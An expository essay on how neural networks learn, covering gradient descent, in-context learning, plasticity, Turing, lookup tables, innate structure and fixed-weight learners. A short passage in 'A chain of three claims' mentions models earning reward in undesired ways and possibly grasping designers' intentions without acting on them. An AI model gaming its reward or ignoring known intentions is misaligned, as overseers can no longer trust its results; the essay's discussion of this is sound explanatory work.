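# Learning, Plasticity and Feedback: What General Ability in Neural Networks Requires and What Training Teaches

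## What it means for a network to learn

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that turns one list of numbers into another. Its behaviour depends on adjustable numbers inside it, which a training procedure sets and no programmer chooses one by one. The language models behind today's chatbots and coding agents are neural networks. Training gave them abilities that nobody knew how to write out as rules, and many people think any generally capable artificial system would have to learn in a similar way. Researchers disagree about what kind of learning general ability requires, whether training on feedback can provide it, and whether the same training would teach a system what its makers wanted from it.

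### Weights, activations and feedback

The adjustable numbers are the network's weights. In a typical network, each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the results, applies a simple fixed function to the sum and passes the result, called an activation, to the next layer of units. Activations exist only while the network processes an input, unless something stores them or feeds them back in, whereas the weights stay the same. The network's output is y = f(x; w), where x is the input and w is all the weights together. The largest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on six openly released language models, has about 379 billion weights and uses about 24 billion of them for any one token, the word or part of a word in which such models read and write.

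Training needs feedback, a signal of how good an output was. Sometimes a correct output exists, and the training procedure measures how far the network's output fell from it. A network with a single weight is enough to show what happens next. Let its prediction be w times x, with w = 1, an input of 2 and a target of 6. The network predicts 2, which is 4 too low. A common measure of error, or loss, is half the squared difference:

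L = ½(wx − t)² = ½(2 − 6)² = 8

The gradient is the slope of this loss as the weight varies. Here it equals (wx − t) × x, which is −4 × 2 = −8, and the minus sign means that raising w would lower the loss. Gradient descent subtracts the gradient times a small number, the step size, from the weight. With a step size of 0.1, the new weight is 1 − 0.1 × (−8) = 1.8. The prediction rises to 3.6 and the loss falls to 2.88. A second step brings w to 2.28 and the loss to about 1.04. Each step leaves 60% of the previous error, so the weight approaches 3, where the loss is zero. With a step size of 0.6, the first step would overshoot to w = 5.8 and nearly double the loss.

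Large networks learn in the same way, except that the procedure computes a slope for every weight and nudges all the weights at once, usually using slopes averaged over many examples. Credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each weight deep inside the network contributed to an error. When a language model learns to predict text, the target is the token that actually came next, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave that token. The loss is 1.39 for a probability of one quarter and 0.69 for one half.

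Often there is no single correct output to copy, and the feedback is a score. *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), Microsoft AI's report on a model built for reasoning, describes how the model's outputs were scored. For mathematics and science problems, software extracts the model's final answer, and a formal checker or another AI model compares it with the known solution. For programming problems, the code has to pass a set of tests. The total reward also includes a term that favours reasoning in English throughout and, for most of the training, a penalty for length, which is heavier on problems the model usually gets right. Training then makes each output the model tried more or less likely according to its score, which is called reinforcement learning. Microsoft AI kept only problems that the model solved in 10 to 80% of its attempts, because a batch of attempts that all succeed or all fail leaves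 almost nothing to compare.

Many goals are hard to score automatically. The teaching slides *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* use the example of a backflip. People can easily pick the better of two backflips, but it is hard to write an exact formula for a good one. In such cases, developers collect human judgements and train on them.

### Making and using a language model

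Developers begin with pretraining, in which the network learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. For the largest K2-Horizon model, this meant 15.1 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics and scientific writing, and it used most of the project's computing power. Pretraining produces a base model, which has learned a great deal but, as *What Broke & Why* (2026) puts it, continues its user's text instead of answering it. Developers often continue the same training on longer, more carefully chosen texts. They then fine-tune the network on examples, so that it learns to imitate good responses to instructions, and apply reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and receives scores. The order of these two stages varies. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes a Swiss project that fine-tuned its models on examples, then applied reinforcement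 learning with checkable rewards, and finally trained them on preferences between responses. The K2-Horizon team instead applied reinforcement learning first, training five copies of its largest model, each for a different area such as search or tool use. It then merged their weights into a single network and fine-tuned that network on demonstrations.

After training, the weights of most deployed models are frozen. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 (2026) gives June 2026 as the date at which the model's knowledge ends, so the model can learn of later events only through its input. The context window, the amount of text a model can process at once, limits that input. Apertus 1.5 has a window of 262,144 tokens, which at the usual rate of about three quarters of an English word per token is just under 200,000 words, or one long book. Earlier turns of a conversation stay in the window,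 but a new conversation starts without them. As the researcher Andrew Lampinen points out in the essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* (2026), a model therefore keeps nothing of what a user explained last time unless it wrote notes. Many systems now let models write notes. In one arrangement in *Continual Learning Bench* (2026), a set of tests for such systems, the model revises a notepad at every turn and the software inserts it at the start of the next step.

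### Three senses of learning

People use "learning" for at least three processes in a system of this kind. The most familiar is training, which changes the weights through a vast number of gradient steps like the one above before anyone uses the model.

A trained model can also adapt within one context, which researchers call in-context learning. *Parallel trade-offs in human cognition and neural networks* (Russin, Pavlick and Frank, 2025) gives an example in which the input pairs "strawberry" with red and "banana" with yellow, then ends with "plum". A large language model will often supply the right colour. The model's weights do not change, but the earlier pairs are part of the input, so they alter the activations and therefore the output.

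A fixed function can behave like a learner. For example, a rule might receive an example pair and a new number, divide the second member of the pair by the first, and multiply the new number by the result. Given the pair (2, 6) and the number 5, the rule returns 15. Given (2, 8) and 5, it returns 20. The example changes what the rule multiplies by, but the rule itself stays the same. The idea that a network might do this is older than language models. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025) traces it to work by Cotter and Conwell on "fixed-weight learning" in the early 1990s.

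Networks acquire the ability to learn in context through weight changes during training. When Russin and colleagues gave a network with random initial weights 32 labelled examples in its context, it could not use them. After training on many related tasks, such networks could solve unseen tasks from examples in context, with their weights frozen. During training, successful in-context learning also reduces how much a network stores in its weights, because a network that gets the answer from its context makes few errors, and small errors produce small weight changes.

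Fewer networks change their weights during use. *Scaling Self-Evolving Agents via Parametric Memory* (2026) describes an agent (a model that carries out tasks in several steps) that updates a small set of added weights as it works. The comparison systems keep summaries or look up stored records, and their weights stay fixed.

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark in which agents work through sequences of professional assignments, puts these possibilities into one equation:

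(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θ is the weights, s is whatever the system retains outside them, such as notes and saved procedures, e is the system's latest experience, and U is the rule that updates θ and s. If the weights are frozen, the update can change only s. Written notes therefore count as adaptation in context. They last, but they affect the model only when the software puts them back into its input.

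Removing the context is one way to test whether a model has stored knowledge in its weights or is relying on information in the context. *Cortex* (2026) defines a "context gap" as the useful effect that information has while it is present. If the model does well with the information and badly without it, the knowledge is not in the weights, and some form of further training is needed to put it there. If the model does badly either way, the problem may be its ability rather than its memory.

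For most purposes, weights can be equated with lasting change and contexts with passing change, but there are exceptions in both directions. Notes can preserve a lesson indefinitely without changing any weight. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight ways of updating a model, including one that adjusts weights during use for a single input and then resets them, so nothing is retained. Lampinen calls the sharp boundary between in-context and weight learning artificial. Synapses in a brain change on timescales from milliseconds to a lifetime, with no equivalent of the day a model's weights are frozen.

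### What "plasticity" refers to

People often claim in debates about AI that general intelligence requires plasticity. This claim means something different for each sense of learning.

If learning means weight change in training, the claim that general ability requires learning means that experience must shape a general system's weights at some stage. Present language models meet that requirement, even if their weights never change again, and only people who expect programmers to write general ability by hand would dispute it. If learning means adaptation in context, a general system must change its behaviour in response to what it meets while in use. A frozen network can do this to the extent that its in-context learning allows, so the dispute is about how much in-context learning can do. The claim rules out frozen models altogether, however well they adapt, only if learning means weight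 change during use. That version is much the strongest, and evidence for the weaker ones does not support it. Lampinen, who thinks continual learning is very important, nonetheless grants that it is "not obviously a necessary feature" for reaching any particular goal with AI.

The word "plasticity" is easily misunderstood because the technical literature uses it for both learning in the weights and learning in context. Lampinen applies it to the weights, saying that a network loses plasticity when earlier training impairs its ability to learn later tasks. Ku, Griffiths and Chan, in *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in transformers*, compare weight change to genetic evolution and in-context learning to an animal's plasticity within its lifetime. *Context and Diversity Matter* (2025) uses the word both ways within a few sentences, reporting the criticism that learning in the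 weights lacks plasticity and then likening in-context learning to biological plasticity. The term "weight plasticity" avoids the ambiguity by referring only to the capacity of weights to keep changing usefully with new experience.

### A chain of three claims

Many expectations about advanced AI rest on three claims. The first is that a generally capable system must learn, because its behaviour is too varied for anyone to write by hand. The second is that the system can learn through training on feedback. The third is that the same training would teach it what its designers mean. Each claim makes the next more interesting but does not imply it.

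Even if hand-coding general ability is hopeless, feedback could still fail to produce it. Training might yield only many narrow tricks that fail on unfamiliar problems, or general ability might require weights that keep changing during use, which training that ends in frozen weights does not provide. Someone can therefore consistently believe that learning is indispensable and that current training is the wrong kind of learning.

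Even if feedback produces a generally capable system, it still rewards what it measures, which may differ from what the designers intended. The one-weight network's only training example pairs 2 with 6, which fits both "multiply by three" and "add four." Training brings the weight to 3 and the loss to zero, so the network predicts 15 for an input of 5. A designer who meant "add four" wanted 9. The training worked correctly, and more steps on the same example would not change the prediction.

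Developers meet the same difficulty in practice. Microsoft AI rewrote most of its multiple-choice questions as open-ended ones because a model can often guess the right option, and a lucky guess earns the same score as sound reasoning. It could also filter out responses that had earned their reward in undesired ways before using the rest for further training. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith describe at length how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, but the preface concedes that their behaviour "might not always reflect the constitution's ideals". So a developer that trains on a written statement of its intentions still treats success as an open question, though the preface doesn't establish how often behaviour and ideals diverge. Training that teaches a system "what its designers mean" may also not be enough, because the system could work out an intention correctly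 and still not act on it.

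## Learned and hand-coded behaviour as routes to general ability

The claim that a generally capable machine must learn goes back at least to Turing (1950), who began by estimating how much work it would take to program one by hand. He guessed that a computer would need to store no more than about a billion binary digits to pass for a person in typed conversation, a challenge now called the Turing test. He could write about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working at that speed every day for fifty years would produce about 1.1 billion digits, if they discarded none. Turing concluded that "some more expeditious method seems desirable."

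Turing's alternative was to program something like a child's mind and then educate it. The experimenter would build one child machine, see how well it learned, change it and try again. Turing compared this to evolution, with the machine's structure as the hereditary material, changes to it as mutations, and the experimenter's judgement as natural selection. It should be quicker than evolution because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can choose a change to fix it. Turing thought rewards and punishments, used much as they are in reinforcement learning today, could be only part of the education. If the teacher had no other way to communicate, the information reaching the machine could not exceed the number of rewards and punishments, so it would also need to take instructions in some language.

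Turing hoped that a child's brain contained little mechanism, because a machine like it would then be easy to program, but he also considered building a complete system of logical inference into the child machine. Researchers have disagreed ever since about how much to build in.

### Knowledge written as rules

Most early AI researchers tried to program an adult mind directly. Chollet recounts in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that many believed they would solve intelligence by encoding human skills as formal rules and storing human knowledge in explicit databases. Until the mid-1980s, AI textbooks often left out learning.

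Hand-coding had successes in expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford built in the 1970s, used several hundred if-then rules to identify the bacteria behind serious infections and recommend antibiotics, and its advice compared well with that of specialists. But MYCIN contained no medical knowledge beyond its rules, and no information about what a patient was. *Essentials of general intelligence* (Voss, 2002) lists the usual complaints that such systems were expensive, slow to build, unreliable, and unable to adapt to unforeseen situations.

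Douglas Lenat thought that expert systems broke down so easily because they lacked common sense, and in 1984 he started the Cyc project to supply it. His team wrote down facts too obvious for an encyclopedia, such as that people stay dead once they die, in a logical language that a program could reason with. Over the following decades they entered millions of these assertions. Companies and government agencies found uses for Cyc, but it never became generally capable. This doesn't prove that every such project must fail, and a defender could argue that Cyc needed still more knowledge. But even in this most ambitious attempt at hand-coding, Lenat saw the hand-written facts as preparation for learning. He hoped that Cyc would eventually know enough to learn the rest by reading.

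Voss puts adaptability on a scale. Hard-coded responses, which do not adapt at all, are at one end, a dog's flexible learning is further along, and human general learning is at the far end. On this view, a system has general intelligence if it can acquire knowledge and skills, however few it starts with. The practical advantage is that "capabilities are learned, not coded". Voss admits that flexibility can make a system worse at a particular task. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, would not have won if its designers had also made it learn languages and direct air traffic. Voss's own design still starts with basic skills that programmers write.

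The best-known argument from the history of the field is Richard Sutton's short essay *The Bitter Lesson*, published in 2019. Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, observed that researchers kept building their own understanding of chess, Go, speech and vision into their programs. This helped for a while. Then general methods that could exploit ever more computing power overtook it. Sutton names two such methods, search and learning, and concludes that researchers should build in the means of discovering things and leave out what people have already discovered. (Sutton also holds that a system should go on learning throughout its life, which is a separate claim.)

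Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" supports learning less directly than people often assume. Deep Blue, one of its examples, won by searching enormous numbers of positions with a method that people had programmed. Sutton's other examples also come from fields with a clear measure of success, such as a won game or a correctly transcribed sentence. The examples show that hand-coding human knowledge of a field is a poor bet where computing power keeps getting cheaper, but they do not establish that hand-coding general ability is impossible.

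### Two levers

A stronger argument, which does not depend on history or labour, starts with two levers. One pays out with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. Nobody knows which is which, and a program gets 100 pulls.

If a programmer fixes all 100 pulls in advance, each pull is as likely to fall on the good lever as on the bad one, so it wins with probability ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.1 = 0.5. Every fixed sequence therefore averages 50 wins. A more skilled programmer could not write a better one, because the information needed to improve it only becomes available once someone pulls a lever.

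Now let the program try each lever once and then keep whichever did better, tossing a coin if they tie. With probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 the good lever pays, the bad one does not, and the program makes the right choice. With probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 the opposite happens and it makes the wrong one. In the remaining 18% of cases the levers tie, and the coin picks correctly half the time. The program therefore settles on the good lever with probability 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.9. Its two trial pulls win once on average, and each of the other 98 wins with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82:

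1 + 98 × 0.82 = 81.36

A program that keeps counting does even better. It gives a lever a point whenever that lever wins or the other one loses, and always pulls the lever with more points. It averages about 89.4 wins, compared with 90 for a program that knows the good lever from the start.

Both of the winning programs are hand-coded, and their code does not change during play. Turing had already asked how a machine can learn if fixed rules completely describe what it will do. He answered that the rules that change in learning are less ambitious and only temporarily valid. "Pull the left lever" is such a rule. The program adopts or drops it based on its observations, while the instructions for comparing the levers stay the same. So the lever argument excludes fixed behaviour but not hand-written learning rules, such as gradient descent.

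The argument also assumes that the environment has some feature that the programmer did not know but the system can learn. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) describes a game in which a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed. If the coins are known to be fair, the best strategy is to guess one head every time, and the player has nothing to learn. If each coin might instead land heads 90% of the time, guessing one would win only 18% of rounds and guessing two would win 81%, so the player benefits from keeping track of the results. A programmer who already knew how the coins were weighted could write the best guess into the program, and learning would be unnecessary.

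A learning rule makes assumptions too. The simple lever program assumes that the good lever stays good. If the levers swap without warning after the fiftieth pull, its average drops to about 49, slightly below a fixed sequence. If the payouts were reshuffled at random before every pull, no rule could average more than 50. Learning helps only when the past is some guide to the future and the learner's built-in assumptions about how the two are related are roughly right.

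### Measuring the influence of experience

Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, turn the difference between the fixed sequence and the adaptive programs into a quantity. They define an agent's plasticity as the influence of its observations on its actions. For a whole run in one environment, where each action comes before the observation that follows it, the definition comes to

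plasticity = Σᵢ I(O₁, …, Oᵢ₋₁ ; Aᵢ | A₁, …, Aᵢ₋₁)

Here Aᵢ is the agent's i-th action, the Os are its observations, and I is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Each term measures how much the agent's observations help predict its next action when its earlier actions are already known. The general definition allows any stretch of observations and any stretch of actions, and takes the largest value over a chosen set of environments.

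A fixed sequence of pulls scores zero. Abel and colleagues prove that every agent whose actions depend only on its own past actions or on how much time has passed also scores zero. If a coin toss decides which lever is good, the simple lever program scores 0.82 bits. Its third pull is equally likely to be left or right, so it carries one bit of uncertainty. The results of the two trial pulls remove that uncertainty except in the 18% of cases where they tie. Every later pull repeats the third, so it adds nothing to the score.

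More plasticity does not mean more success. Suppose a program makes its first pull at random, then pulls left after any win and right after any loss. Its last observation completely determines its next action, and its plasticity over 100 pulls is about 47 bits, but it averages exactly 50 wins. Plasticity measures how strongly experience influences behaviour, not whether that influence helps.

Abel and colleagues also prove that an agent cannot have maximum plasticity and maximum empowerment over the same stretch of time. Empowerment is the influence of an agent's actions on what it later observes. They illustrate this limit with a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a light and a lever. In the room at one end, the lever does nothing and the light changes at random, so the mouse has the most to learn from watching it. In the room at the other end, the mouse controls the light completely and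 learns nothing from watching it. A useful agent needs some plasticity and some empowerment, but it can have them at different times.

This definition concerns behaviour and ignores weights. Abel and colleagues are open about this choice and note that the same mathematics could instead measure how much observations influence an agent's internal state. Under the current definition, a network with frozen weights can have high plasticity, as long as its input affects what it does.

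By this measure, every agent has zero plasticity in a fully deterministic environment. Suppose the left lever always gives a reward and the right one never does. A program that tries both and settles on the left has learned something in the everyday sense, but its actions fully determine its observations, so the observations add no information. If a coin toss first decides which lever gives the reward, the same program has one bit of plasticity.

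### Two definitions of general intelligence

The levers show that some tasks reward adaptation. Whether general ability requires adaptation depends partly on what general ability is, and the two most influential formal definitions differ on that.

Legg and Hutter surveyed definitions by psychologists and distilled them into an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They noticed how often the psychologists mentioned learning and adaptation, and inferred that an intelligent agent must face environments it does not fully know. Their formal version adds up the agent's performance over every environment that a computer program could describe:

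Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

The agent is π and an environment is μ. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, which the definition caps at 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so an environment with a 10-bit description counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit description.

The weights follow Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, but the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, followed by 58. Intelligence tests count 10 as correct, which Legg and Hutter take as a sign that preferring simple explanations is part of intelligence. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their focus on decisions in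 many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The objection matters because the measure needs some basis for weighting problems. If every conceivable problem counted equally, no method would beat any other on average (the No Free Lunch theorem), so learners would have no advantage over fixed programs.

On this measure, a very crude learner outranks Deep Blue. Legg and Hutter imagine an agent that records which action brought the most reward after each observation, repeats that action 90% of the time and otherwise acts at random. It would be hopeless at chess, but it would learn simple patterns in a huge number of environments where Deep Blue would learn none. No procedure can compute K in general, so nobody can compute the two scores, and the ranking rests on argument.

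However, the formula has no term for learning. *Universal Intelligence* treats an agent as any function from its history so far to its next action, and places no limits on the agent's internal workings. An agent that chose well in every environment because someone had prepared all its choices in advance would score as highly as one that worked them out.

Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge, its experience and the difficulty of what it has to generalise to. He argues that skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce it with built-in knowledge or with training data. An engineer who scripts a chatbot by writing an answer to each possible question supplies the intelligence, and the program is only its product. With enough data, a table could master any video game that can supply unlimited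 examples. It would store the right move for a dense sample of situations and answer each new situation with the move for the nearest stored one. The table would learn, but only in the sense of filling in gaps between situations it had already seen.

Chollet regards learning as necessary for adapting to new information but far from sufficient for intelligence. He also distinguishes two tests that people easily confuse. The first is whether a system can handle situations it has not met before. The second, stricter test is whether it can handle situations that neither it nor its developers have met, which prevents a programmer's foresight from being counted as the program's ability. Because the stricter test applies equally to hand-coded and trained systems, it is a fairer way to compare them than asking how each was made.

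The expert in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, doubts that a notion as broad as intelligence reduces to efficiency in acquiring skills, but finds it hard to deny that such efficiency is one manifestation of intelligence. The choice of definition matters a great deal here because Chollet's makes the claim that general intelligence requires learning true almost by definition, whereas Legg and Hutter's makes it a substantive claim about what can perform well. Under their definition, someone could refute the claim by describing a system that performs well everywhere without learning.

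### The look-up table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described such a system for conversation. He imagined programmers listing every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one party's replies are sensible, and a simple machine that stores the list. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins that way and prints the next line. When the judge replies, it looks for one that begins with all three sentences, and so on. The machine would pass an hour's Turing test, yet Block concluded that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because programmers thought of every clever remark it makes.

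The lever argument doesn't rule out the table, because it excluded only behaviour that ignores experience. A table can have a separate entry for every possible history of wins and losses, and someone could fill it in so that it reproduced the counting program exactly. It would then average the same 89.4 wins and have the same plasticity. Hand-coded responses can therefore, in principle, match any learner over a limited period.

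In practice, the table quickly becomes too large to store. Before its last pull, the lever player has seen 99 results, each a win or a loss. Covering every history up to that point takes 2¹⁰⁰ − 1 entries, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. At one bit per entry, they would fill about 160 quadrillion one-terabyte drives, while the program they replace is a few lines long. An agent that has made 300 one-bit observations could have any of 2³⁰⁰ histories, about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. A single small black-and-white picture holds more than 300 bits. Block estimates that there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible hour-long conversations, assuming about 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences and a hundred sentences an hour.

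Block replied that his machine only had to be logically possible. He was attacking a claim about the concept of intelligence, that it is nothing more than the capacity to respond sensibly, and one conceivable counterexample is enough to refute that claim. But anyone building a capable system needs a machine that can physically exist, and any such machine has to treat many different histories alike. It will behave well only if the histories it groups together call for the same response. Grouping histories this way is generalisation, and a programmer or a training process has to find the right groupings.

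Philosophers still dispute Block's conclusion. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, points out that nobody would have to invent the table's entries one by one. If a computer program could model a human mind, an automatic procedure could convert that program into a table, which would be an "optimized" version of the program with a fixed lifespan. In that case, McDermott sees no reason to credit the program with mental states and deny them to the table. *Behaviorism and psychologism* objects to a different step in Block's argument, maintaining that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, shows its lack of intelligence.

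Whichever side of that dispute is right, the ability comes from the programmers in Block's version and from the program that the table copies in McDermott's. Neither version gives a way to reach general ability without already having it. Block does not object to designed intelligence as such. He says that if engineers gave a machine general mechanisms for learning and solving problems, the intelligence it went on to show would be its own.

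### What animals are born with

The strongest evidence for built-in ability comes from animals. In *A critique of pure learning* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that most animal behaviour does not come from clever learning. Spiders hatch ready to hunt, and foals can walk within hours. Deer mice dig burrows in the shape typical of their own species, even when another species raises them. An animal that had to learn everything from experience would usually die before it learned enough to survive. Zador concluded that evolution has equipped brains with wiring that handles many tasks from the start and makes the remaining learning fast.

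The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has made a similar point against AI researchers who claim to start from a blank slate. His main example is AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that taught itself chess, Go and shogi by playing against itself. AlphaZero learned no moves from people, but its designers gave it the rules, a method of searching through future positions and a network suited to patterns on a board. Marcus thinks a system with general ability would need a good deal more built in, and suggests starting with ways of representing objects, places, paths and causes, and the ability to apply one operation to many things.

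In a 2015 essay, *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, Jacob Cannell argues the opposite case, that all significant mental algorithms are learned. In Cannell's account, the innate parts are the learning and reward machinery, a rough initial architecture and a small library of simple circuits. Cannell contrasts this with the view, common in evolutionary psychology, that the mind is a collection of special-purpose programs that evolved for jobs such as recognising faces or choosing mates.

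Cannell's best evidence is a 2000 experiment in which Sharma and colleagues rerouted nerve signals from ferrets' eyes to the part of the brain that normally processes sound. That region developed the kinds of feature detectors found in visual cortex, and the ferrets could use it to see, though less well than with a normal visual cortex. Similarly, some blind people who navigate by clicking and listening for echoes process those echoes largely in what would otherwise be visual cortex. These findings make it hard to believe that each patch of cortex comes with its own program. They are weaker evidence about the rest of the brain, and the ferrets' eyes and the signals coming from them were still innate. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* also acknowledges that anatomists find the same regions doing the same jobs in the same places in nearly every brain, which seems to favour the evolutionary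 psychologists.

Both sides appeal to the size of the genome. Human DNA has about 3 billion base pairs, each of which can store two bits, so it holds at most 6 billion bits, or about 750 megabytes. A brain has around 100 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections. Identifying one neuron among 100 billion takes about 37 bits, so listing where every connection leads would take about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. That is about 600,000 times what the genome could hold even if all of it were devoted to the brain, so only a very small brain can have its wiring specified connection by connection.

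Cannell infers from the genome's limited capacity that the content of a large brain must come mostly from learning. Zador infers from the same limit that the genome must contain compact rules for growing the wiring, and that evolution has favoured rules that produce useful circuits. The arithmetic rules out an innate wiring diagram that is both enormous and irregular, but it cannot settle which of them is right, because a short description can produce a large, regular structure. *Universal Intelligence* gives the extreme case of a string of a trillion zeros, which a program of a few lines can print. The genome's 6 billion bits are also a substantial amount, six times what Turing thought a machine would need to hold a conversation.

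An obvious reply to Zador is that evolution is itself a kind of learning. It produces variations, keeps those that work and stores the results in DNA, much as training stores them in weights. Zador largely accepts this comparison, and suggests that training an artificial network may correspond to evolution and an animal's own learning combined. Counting evolution as learning preserves the claim that general ability has to come from some process that learns, since nobody wrote the spider's hunting behaviour. But it means abandoning the claim that each individual must acquire its abilities from its own experience. It also broadens "learning" to include every source of ability except deliberate design.

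The remaining disagreement is narrower and concerns how much structure human designers should supply. Marcus wants them to supply more of what evolution gave animals. Sutton's history suggests that whatever they supply by hand will eventually hold the system back. Chollet thinks the human mind is probably neither a blank slate nor a collection of special-purpose programs, and that most intelligent systems combine a lot of prior knowledge with a lot of experience. The animal evidence fits his view best, but it doesn't show which structure engineers should build in, or whether a large enough training run would produce that structure anyway.

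### Programs written by language models

Turing's estimate assumed that people would write the program. Language models can now write programs, and in 2024 some AI safety researchers proposed using them to build capable AI out of ordinary readable code. A model would write the system piece by piece, and each change would go through automatic tests and review before being merged, as in a normal software project. Small neural networks would do only the jobs that were hard to do in plain code. The appeal is safety, because engineers could read such a program and delete an unwanted skill before running it, whereas nobody can read a skill directly from a network's billions of weights.

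Advocates of hand-coding estimate that someone who learned one new concept every minute for twenty years would learn about 10 million. At ten lines of code per concept, that makes 100 million lines, roughly the size of a large computer operating system. A team of programmers would need years to write this much code, but fast code-writing models might not. If the estimate is roughly right, Turing's original reason for preferring a child machine is much weaker.

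The calculation may be far off, because it assumes that a concept fits into ten lines, and many concepts have resisted every attempt to write them down. Nobody has managed to write explicit rules for recognising a cat in a photograph, for example. The advocates tried something similar with flowers, combining small networks trained to spot petals and flower heads. Their system distinguished pictures of one kind of flower from other pictures 76% of the time, compared with 92% for a small network trained in the usual way. They say the central uncertainty is whether general ability can take a modular, readable form at all.

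Chess is a better precedent for hand-coded ability. Stockfish was already far stronger than any human player before its developers added a neural network in 2020, and it had gained more than 700 points on the standard rating scale while its code stayed about the same length. But its developers relied on feedback to choose that code. Volunteers proposed thousands of changes, and the project tested them in huge numbers of games against the old version and kept those that won.

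The same is true of the proposal as a whole, because the language model that writes the code learned to do so from an enormous amount of human text, and the tests that accept or reject its changes are a form of feedback. Plain code may well be a better place than weights to store the results of learning, because people can inspect it. But a system built this way would not show that general ability is possible without learning, any more than the spider does.

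The finished program would also need a way to find out which lever gives a reward, because even a language model that writes excellent code cannot know this in advance. A model could easily write such a procedure, but the advocates want reviewers to check the entire system before it runs, and they rule out continuous learning afterwards. They accept the loss of flexibility because, for the most part, they are not trying to build a general agent. They would prefer many limited programs that work together, and they consider a fully autonomous general system too dangerous even if people could read every line of its code.

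## The view that a network with frozen weights can learn new tasks

The program that counts wins and losses on two levers learns by updating a tally while its code stays the same. A network with frozen weights can learn the same way if it keeps its tally in its activations. The strongest form of this view is that general learning needs no weight change after training. Training has to put a good learning procedure into the weights, and the activations can then hold everything specific to a new task.

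### A weight held as an activation

In *Fixed-weight networks can learn*, Cotter and Conwell (1990) proved that a network can, in principle, learn without changing any of its connections. Their theorem concerns recurrent networks, in which some units feed their outputs back in at the next step, so values can persist between steps. For most of the networks and learning algorithms in use at the time, a recurrent network with fixed weights can approximate what the original network and its learning algorithm do together.

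The proof is less mysterious than it sounds, because a learning algorithm is itself a function. It takes the old weight, the input and the error, and returns a new weight, and networks are good at approximating functions. Younger, Hochreiter and Conwell (2001), in *Meta-Learning with Backpropagation*, describe how to convert a single connection. The one-weight network that starts at 1 and sees an input of 2 with a target of 6 will serve as the example. Its learning rule, with a step size of 0.1, is

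new w = w − 0.1 × (wx − t) × x

A small network can compute this rule. It needs the old w for each update, so its output feeds back into its input. The value that was a weight is now an activation, a, circulating in this loop. The original connection multiplied x by an adjustable weight, so a unit that multiplies x by a replaces it. Ordinary units only add up weighted inputs, but a group of them can approximate this product because ax = ¼[(a + x)² − (a − x)²] and ordinary units can approximate a square.

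The loop's value, a, starts at 1. Given the input 2, the network outputs 2. It then receives the target, 6, and the loop's value becomes 1 − 0.1 × (−4) × 2 = 1.8. The next presentation raises it to 2.28, and further presentations bring it closer to 3, exactly as happened with the weight before. If the examples change to an input of 2 with a target of 8, the value approaches 4 instead. The real weights (the 0.1, the numbers that make up the multiplication, and the strength of the loop) do not change.

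The strength of the loop has to be very close to 1, as Younger and colleagues derived and confirmed in experiments. If each trip round the loop kept only 90% of the value, a stored value of 3 would shrink to about 1.05 after ten steps without new examples. Resetting the activations erases what the network learned from the examples.

The theorem also has limits. Klos, Kalle Kossio and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamical learning of dynamics*, state the general result behind it, which is that a recurrent network with suitable fixed weights can approximate any smooth dynamics with bounded inputs for a finite time. Small errors may therefore build up over a long run. A fixed network that imitates one with a billion adjustable weights must also store a billion values, though the overhead can be modest. Cotter and Conwell (1993), in *Universal Approximation by Phase Series and Fixed-Weight Networks*,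 converted one kind of network by feeding its weights in as inputs, and this only doubled the number of units. A more serious limit is that the theorem proves suitable weights exist but doesn't provide a way to find them.

### Learners that training finds

Hochreiter, Younger and Conwell (2001), in *Learning To Learn Using Gradient Descent*, used gradient descent to find a learning algorithm. They regarded a recurrent network with random weights as already having a very poor learning algorithm, which training could improve. Each training sequence came from a single function. At every step the network received a new input together with the correct answer to the previous one, and had to predict the current answer. The answers came one step late because the network could otherwise have copied them. The function changed from one sequence to the next, so memorising answers in the weights was no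 use. Every wrong prediction counted as an error, so training favoured procedures that learned from few examples.

Simpler recurrent networks failed at this. Only the LSTM worked, a design with memory loops of strength 1 and gates that control what enters them. The hardest task used quadratic functions of two variables, each with six randomly chosen coefficients. After training on 128 of these functions, an LSTM with 5,373 weights could learn a new one from about 35 examples. Six well-placed examples are enough in principle to determine the coefficients, but Hochreiter and his co-authors knew of no other step-by-step learning method that came close to 35.

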